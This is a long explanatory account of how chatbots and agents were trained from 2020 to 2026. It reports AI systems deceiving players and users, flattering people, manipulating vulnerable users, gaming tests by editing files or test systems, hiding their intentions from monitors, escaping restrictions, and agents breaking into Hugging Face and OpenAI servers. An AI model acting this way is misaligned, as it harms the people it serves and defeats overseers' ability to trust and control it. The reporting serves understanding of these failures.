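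Google trained its chatbot Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It had 2.6 billion parameters and learned to predict each message from up to seven earlier ones. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had paid workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second measure was necessary because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" gave replies that made sense 70% of the time. None of those replies were specific, so the program averaged 35% over the two measures. Meena averaged 79% and people 86%.

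Versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored better with the judges, and differences in prediction explained 93% of the variation in scores. Adiwardana and colleagues therefore thought that better prediction alone might produce a human-like chatbot.

Google's next system showed what prediction left out. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained models with up to 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web pages. Larger models made more sense but were hardly any safer, since the training text contained both safe and unsafe replies and the objective rewarded predicting either. The researchers asked paid workers to rate replies and trained LaMDA to predict those ratings. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, dropped any it rated as unsafe, and ranked the others by

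3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

A dull reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 3.2, and a livelier one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 3.7, so LaMDA would send the livelier one.

Among replies that made claims about the world, Thoppilan and colleagues also measured the share that a known source supported, which they called groundedness. In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, but Miró's career was over before her first solo exhibitions. A second stage of the system, trained to use a search engine, found no support for the claim. It substituted a true one, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and added a link. With this stage, LaMDA's groundedness reached 73.2%, still well below that of people who could use the same search tools.

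### Training on preferences

LaMDA used ratings mainly to select replies. Preference training, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, uses them to change the model that writes the replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they did it with about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations.
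2. For another 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, the model produced between four and nine answers, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings.
4. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts, and training adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores.

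The reward model turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a contractor will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, it predicts an 82% chance that the contractor chose A. This percentage comes from the same logistic curve used in the shop's model and Google's click predictor, applied here to the difference between two scores. If the contractor chose A, the training penalty is −ln(0.82), or 0.20. If the contractor chose B, the penalty is 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together.

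Contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs, so no reward model could match them all. A language model trained only to raise the score might also find odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Step 4 therefore maximises

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability from the model after step 1. The second term grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and β sets how much this costs. If only answers A and B were possible and the starting model gave each 50%, the best result with β at 1 would be to give A 82% and B 18%. With β at 0.25, A would get 99.8%. (In general, the best probabilities are proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β).)

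Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens without enough restraint, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected answers more and more strongly for the smaller model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. When a program writes many answers and picks the one with the highest score, the true gain roughly follows

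R = d(α − βd),

where d measures the distance from the starting model, and α and β (a different β) depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

OpenAI had encountered a version of this problem when it first tried preference training, on simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that the person judging the video thought it had succeeded.

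InstructGPT was nonetheless a large improvement. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

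Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter version that raters liked did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness first during training. They acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

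### Cicero: conversation with a plan behind it

InstructGPT answers one prompt at a time, and its reward does not depend on what the user does next. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system Meta built that used conversation to win a game. In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private, then write orders that all take effect at once. Players usually need one another's support to advance, but no promise is binding.

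A program that learned only by playing copies of itself would be at a disadvantage here. It might play well by habits that its copies share but that people would neither expect nor trust. Cicero therefore started from about 40,000 online games between people, with nearly 13 million messages. It worked in a cycle:

1. One model predicted every player's likely orders from the board and the messages.
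2. A planner improved these predictions, on the assumption that players look for good moves but do not stray too far from human habits.
3. Cicero chose its own orders, along with orders it would like the other player in the conversation to give.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages that fitted both sets of orders.
5. Filters discarded bad messages, and Cicero planned again after each exchange.

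Cicero's planner used the same mathematics as the drift penalty. It made the probability of a move proportional to the probability that a person would play it, multiplied by e^(value/λ). Suppose people in a certain position attack 20% of the time and hold 80%, and the planner values attacking at 0.6 and holding at 0.5. Cicero would expect an attack 23% of the time with λ at 0.5, and 65% of the time with λ at 0.05, because a smaller λ gives a move's value more weight relative to habit.

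Some filters were classifiers trained to tell real messages from deliberately corrupted ones, which let them catch contradictions and nonsense. Another checked that a message fitted the planned orders. Another estimated how a message would change the other players' moves and blocked it if that would leave Cicero worse off, for example because the message revealed a planned attack.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants. Turns lasted five minutes, which kept negotiations short. Only one player later mentioned suspecting that an account belonged to a program.

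Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, and said it would not intentionally betray an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI Deception*, using Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then promised England support if anybody invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed it. In another game, after being offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

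The dispute is partly about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, which does not require intention. The message about a girlfriend clearly fits this definition, though Cicero was probably imitating what people wrote in its training data. Meta's design made each message match Cicero's plan at the time of writing, so later changes of plan could explain many of the broken promises. That explanation is weaker for the North Sea, where Cicero was making incompatible promises to two players at about the same time. Park and colleagues are therefore right that the design did not keep Cicero honest.

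Cicero may not have won by lying. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players, but the researchers credited its strategy and found it poor at both deception and persuasion.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after Meta announced Cicero. OpenAI used InstructGPT's training method with a different kind of data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies (OpenAI, 2022). In one example from the launch post, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, whereas ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

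The model underlying ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, and developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3 since 2020. ChatGPT added a free web page where people could type a request in ordinary language and then ask for changes, which was new to most of them. It had a million users within about five days, according to Bove (2023) in Fortune. ITIF (2023), an American technology think tank, cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by mid-2025.

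### A Turing test in 2025

Chatbots can now pass a short version of the test that Turing proposed in 1950. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran it for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two five-minute text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants, students and paid online volunteers, took turns as judges and as the people being judged.

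| Program | How often judges picked it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

When judges had to decide which was the person, GPT-4.5 or a real person, they picked GPT-4.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have picked it 50% of the time.

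The persona was a prompt telling the model to behave like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Critics attribute the models' success to the researchers' prompt rather than the models themselves, and both models do fail without it. But someone who wanted to deceive people could write such a prompt too, so the practical worry largely remains. A more serious limit is the length of the test. A typical game had only eight messages, and many judges made small talk about the other person's day, which hardly tests knowledge or reasoning. Nearly a quarter picked ELIZA over a real person as the human, which suggests that some were not judging very carefully.

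The result is good evidence that strangers cannot reliably tell from a short chat whether they are talking to a person, but much weaker evidence about intelligence. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim, as Thomas Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM. The researchers who built Meena had avoided the issue by telling their judges from the start that they were talking to a chatbot.

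People who know this still respond as if somebody were there. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that coherent, responsive text invites people to treat it as the work of an agent, even if they don't believe it is. Some people do come to believe it. In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing LaMDA, had concluded that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him.

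### Invented facts

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. When the other side could not find them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too. A judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT wrote text in the form of a legal citation, while users like Schwartz assumed it had looked the cases up. At that time it did not search the web or hold a database of facts. Haigh calls such models "engines of bullshit", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for confident talk by people who do not care whether it is true.

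Preference training reduced this problem in InstructGPT but cannot easily remove it. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that this stage of training had "no source of truth", only raters' opinions. Demonstrations can also make the problem worse. Suppose a contractor knows that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou and writes that as the answer. If the model did not pick up this fact in pretraining, it learns from the example to give a name confidently when it does not know one. The best demonstration would have been "I don't know", but the contractor cannot tell which facts the model lacks. Training ChatGPT on more cautious answers made it decline questions it could have answered.

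Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fabrication by language models, usually called hallucination, is partly due to the tests that developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who choose the highest-scoring model choose one that guesses. The paper proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know".

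The argument explains why guessing persists, but it does not make the model's confidence reliable, which the penalty requires. Chatbots have since improved, partly because they can now search the web, as LaMDA did. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, in its own test, its updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers with factual errors than an earlier model on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. If the earlier model made errors in 30% of its answers, a 68% reduction would still leave errors in about 10%, too many for a lawyer who did not check the answers.

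### Flattery

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it looks. This already affected the first chatbots. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was too wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

Raters also like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user merely asked whether they were sure, and one version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

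To find the cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong. The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also included a helpful explanation of the mistake, the flattering answer still scored higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. The models already flattered users to some extent before preference training began, so that training was not the only cause.

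In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic with an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

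OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under an answer. It thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

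### How ratings differ from clicks

A thumbs-up is in some ways a better signal than a click, because people rate an answer after reading it but click an advertisement before they know what is behind it. A misleading headline alone is therefore not enough to get a thumbs-up. But users can't tell from reading an answer whether a court case it cites exists. Clicks and ratings are both proxies that record what the user thought at the time.

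They differ more in what can exploit them. An ad auction or a social media feed can choose only among items that somebody has already written. If deceptive ads get more clicks, dishonest advertisers have to discover this and write them. Preference training can produce deceptive text without anyone discovering that it works, because the model can generate any text and training makes highly rated text more likely. A chatbot can also tailor its answer to one person, whereas an advertiser writes one text for thousands.

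Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot on ratings from users simulated by another language model. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs when they were tempted to. When only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation, manipulate them and treat everyone else normally.

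An example with invented numbers shows why training would lead there. Suppose all users rate honest answers 7 out of 10, while the vulnerable 2% rate manipulative answers 10 and everyone else rates them 2. A system that was honest with everyone would average 7, and one that manipulated everyone would average 2.16. One that manipulated only the vulnerable users would average 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 10, or 7.06, the highest of the three. A company watching the average would see it rise by less than 1%, and a tester who did not seem vulnerable would get only honest answers.

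Real users might behave differently from simulated ones, and the chatbot was trained directly on the simulated users' ratings with few of the safeguards a company would use. The experiment therefore shows that training on user ratings can produce manipulation, but not how common such manipulation is in products. Two obvious safeguards, mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the manipulation.

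Hired raters are less exposed to this kind of influence because they judge advice about someone else's life, and a company can give them instructions and time to look things up. For LaMDA, Google paid people to research the claims in thousands of replies. This research is slow and expensive, while ratings from hundreds of millions of users cost a company almost nothing.

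## Models trained to reason and act, 2024–2026

A program can check some answers without a human rater, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running a piece of code to test it. Flattery has no effect on these checks. From 2024, companies used them to train language models by trial and error, as they had earlier trained game programs on wins and losses. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024, but explained little about its training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* and released the model's parameters.

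This kind of training made models much better at long tasks on a computer. It also rewarded them for passing checks in unintended ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers while trying to pass a test.

### Eight answers to one question

DeepSeek started with a model that had only been pretrained. It gave the model maths and programming problems and used fixed rules to reward it for correct final answers, code that ran correctly, and reasoning and answers in the right format. Nobody wrote examples of good reasoning for it to copy, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

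The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

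Two restraints keep the model from changing too fast. The first caps the credit for raising a token's probability during training on one batch of answers. With a typical cap of 20%, if a token had a probability of 30% when the model wrote the answer, raising it past 36% brings no further credit. The second penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, as in InstructGPT's training.

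Earlier methods needed a second network to estimate how well an answer was likely to do. Comparing answers within a group made that network unnecessary, but if all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also biases training by giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For example, a single right answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65.

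*OR Else* (2026) describes another bias, which can favour long answers. The usual version of the method divides each answer's advantage among its tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens receives only 0.00058 per token, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers.

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. During training, it went from solving about 16% of problems at the first attempt on a qualifying exam for the American maths olympiad to solving more than 70%. Its responses also grew much longer, as it began to check its work and start again when an approach failed. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since the checker tested only the final answer.

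For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, which included ordinary writing as well as reasoning. DeepSeek kept learned preference rewards, of the kind used for ChatGPT, out of the reasoning stages because models learn to exploit them, and used them only in the last stage.

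Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the original models many attempts at each problem and found that they eventually solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training may mostly raise that 2% to something like 60%, which is still a large change for someone who asks once. Nvidia researchers reported in the same year that a model trained for longer solved some puzzles the original model never had, so the original model's abilities are probably not a hard limit on what training can achieve.

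### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, developers connect it to an ordinary program, called a harness, that runs a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page.
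3. The harness carries out the request.
4. It adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

Suppose the shop from the first section asks an agent why its website rejects a voucher. The agent might search the code for the word "voucher", run a test, read the error message, change a line and run the test again. In training, the whole sequence counts as one answer, and the reward may depend only on whether the test passes at the end.

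The record also serves as the agent's memory, and it can hold only a limited amount of text. When it fills up, the harness has to drop the oldest entries or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction.

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To finish long tasks reliably, it has to notice and correct its mistakes, which agents in 2024 often failed to do. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, reviewed about 150 failures by agents running on GPT-4o and found that they sometimes gave up abruptly or reached conclusions that their earlier reasoning didn't support. METR judged that about half of the failures looked fixable with more training or a better harness. Training on checkable tasks rewards persistence, and agents in 2026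 had a very different fault.

Tools also create a new way to attack a model. The harness puts the user's instructions and the contents of web pages into the same record, so if a page contains text such as "ignore the customer and send me the password", the model may obey it. Developers call this prompt injection, and they train models to resist it, but with only partial success.

### Games again, for models that were not built to play them

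Researchers now use games to test general-purpose models, because a game has a clear result and requires many decisions in a row.

Google and its data-science site Kaggle opened the Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight general-purpose models. The models received the position as text, were not allowed to use a chess program, and lost if they kept proposing illegal moves. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went out in the first round because it could not keep finding legal moves. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Even the winner played far below Deep Blue's level. In 2026 the organisers added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles and try to persuade each other to make mistakes.

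Pokémon games require more patience than tactical skill. When Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red* in February 2025, the model spent days wandering in one cave. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May after about 800 hours, using a harness that gave it information about the map. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But the web has many guides to these games, so finishing one doesn't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

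ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests that directly. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can train on them. People can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game by trying everything scores badly. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

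On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
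| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and compacts the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised the score to 38.3% and cut the amount of text to about a sixth.

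Astra's 62.7% is the better figure for comparison with March, because the Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% from the second harness is closer to what a customer would get, since OpenAI's own products preserve reasoning in the same way. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts settings that any customer can use, but said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", according to The Decoder. Reasoning effort mattered much less with the second harness, which suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the first was retaining what it had already worked out.

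### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Results in games don't show how much useful work an agent can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a logistic curve, like the one in the shop's model, to predict success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

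Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. At 60 minutes the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. At two hours they are 1 to 2, or 33%, and at 15 minutes they are 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five can therefore trust it only with tasks of about 15 minutes or less.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
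|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from a table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. They predate a March correction that lowered the recent values by up to 20%. In that table, the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every six or seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

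METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few tasks that long. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a 2025 study of 18 real software tasks, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use without further work. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined software tasks, but weaker evidence that a model with a 16-hour horizon could do two days of an employee's work.

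### Passing the check without doing the task

In the group-relative update, an answer that passes the check by cheating gets the same advantage as one that passes honestly. Suppose a programming task is impossible, and the model tries it eight times. Seven attempts fail, including one that correctly reports that the task cannot be done. The eighth alters the test so that it passes, and gets an advantage of +2.65, while the honest report gets −0.38. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest reporting less likely. This is specification gaming, as with the boat in CoastRunners, but an agent with access to a computer has many more ways to do it.

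Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), of the research group Palisade, gave an early example in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. In some games, o1-preview edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning one. Without any hint that it should cheat, o1-preview tried to in about 37% of games, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 11%. Older models such as GPT-4o tried only after hints. The instructions did not forbid changing the file, but a request to win at chess ordinarily means winning by legal moves.

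*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports similar behaviour in METR's own tests. On a set of difficult research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs, for example by tampering with the timer on a task that asked for faster code. On a larger set of ordinary software tasks, the rate was below 1%, possibly because the model could not see how METR would score them. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" every time, so not knowing the user's wishes does not explain the cheating.

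Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. METR published time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust, because they depended on how it counted the model's cheating. Suppose a model completes 10 of 20 long tasks honestly, passes 6 by cheating and fails 4. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if those 6 tasks are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. It is unclear which figure best describes what the model could do without cheating.

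A model's written reasoning often reveals that it is cheating. In one case that OpenAI later found, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. In its reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was a problem, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that strong penalties for such reasoning during training taught a model to stop mentioning its intentions while it continued to cheat.

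### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

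Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help in a shared service that the agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and began using the service as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study with Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

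Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the days the agents spent looking for a way to make their cheating look legitimate gained them nothing in the test.

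The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the rest. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that somebody had left exposed online. They were for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran programs on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

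Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's security systems raised an alert on 19 July, and the company publicly acknowledged its part two days later.

Early accounts said the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation accounts for more of the behaviour, since many agents already had their flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's account overlaps with METR's, as it also describes agents that continued the attack for days because of their beliefs about the scorer.

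METR inferred the motive from written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. It had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, though it describes such AI analysts as often unreliable. Anthropic's study of addition showed that written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what a network computes. But here the agents wrote their plans before acting, and hundreds of agents then did what the plans described.

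Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One paused, writing that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

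About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The ones METR found were small trials meant to deceive the automatic scorer. METR rarely saw signs that agents were trying to deceive people, although successful deception would have been harder to find.

OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the internal model had rewarded attempts to probe hidden files and test systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. The company plans to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which would reverse the signs in the example of the impossible programming task.

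The company had also missed warnings. Agents first used the shared service to leave messages in May, and an internal team noticed this late that month, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings. OpenAI had programs that monitor models' reasoning but did not run them on this test. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

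In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym. Ordinary users of its products therefore probably faced much less risk from this behaviour. But a company has to test models without some of these safeguards to find out what they can do, so the tests have become dangerous.

### Pauses and a shelved release

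On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

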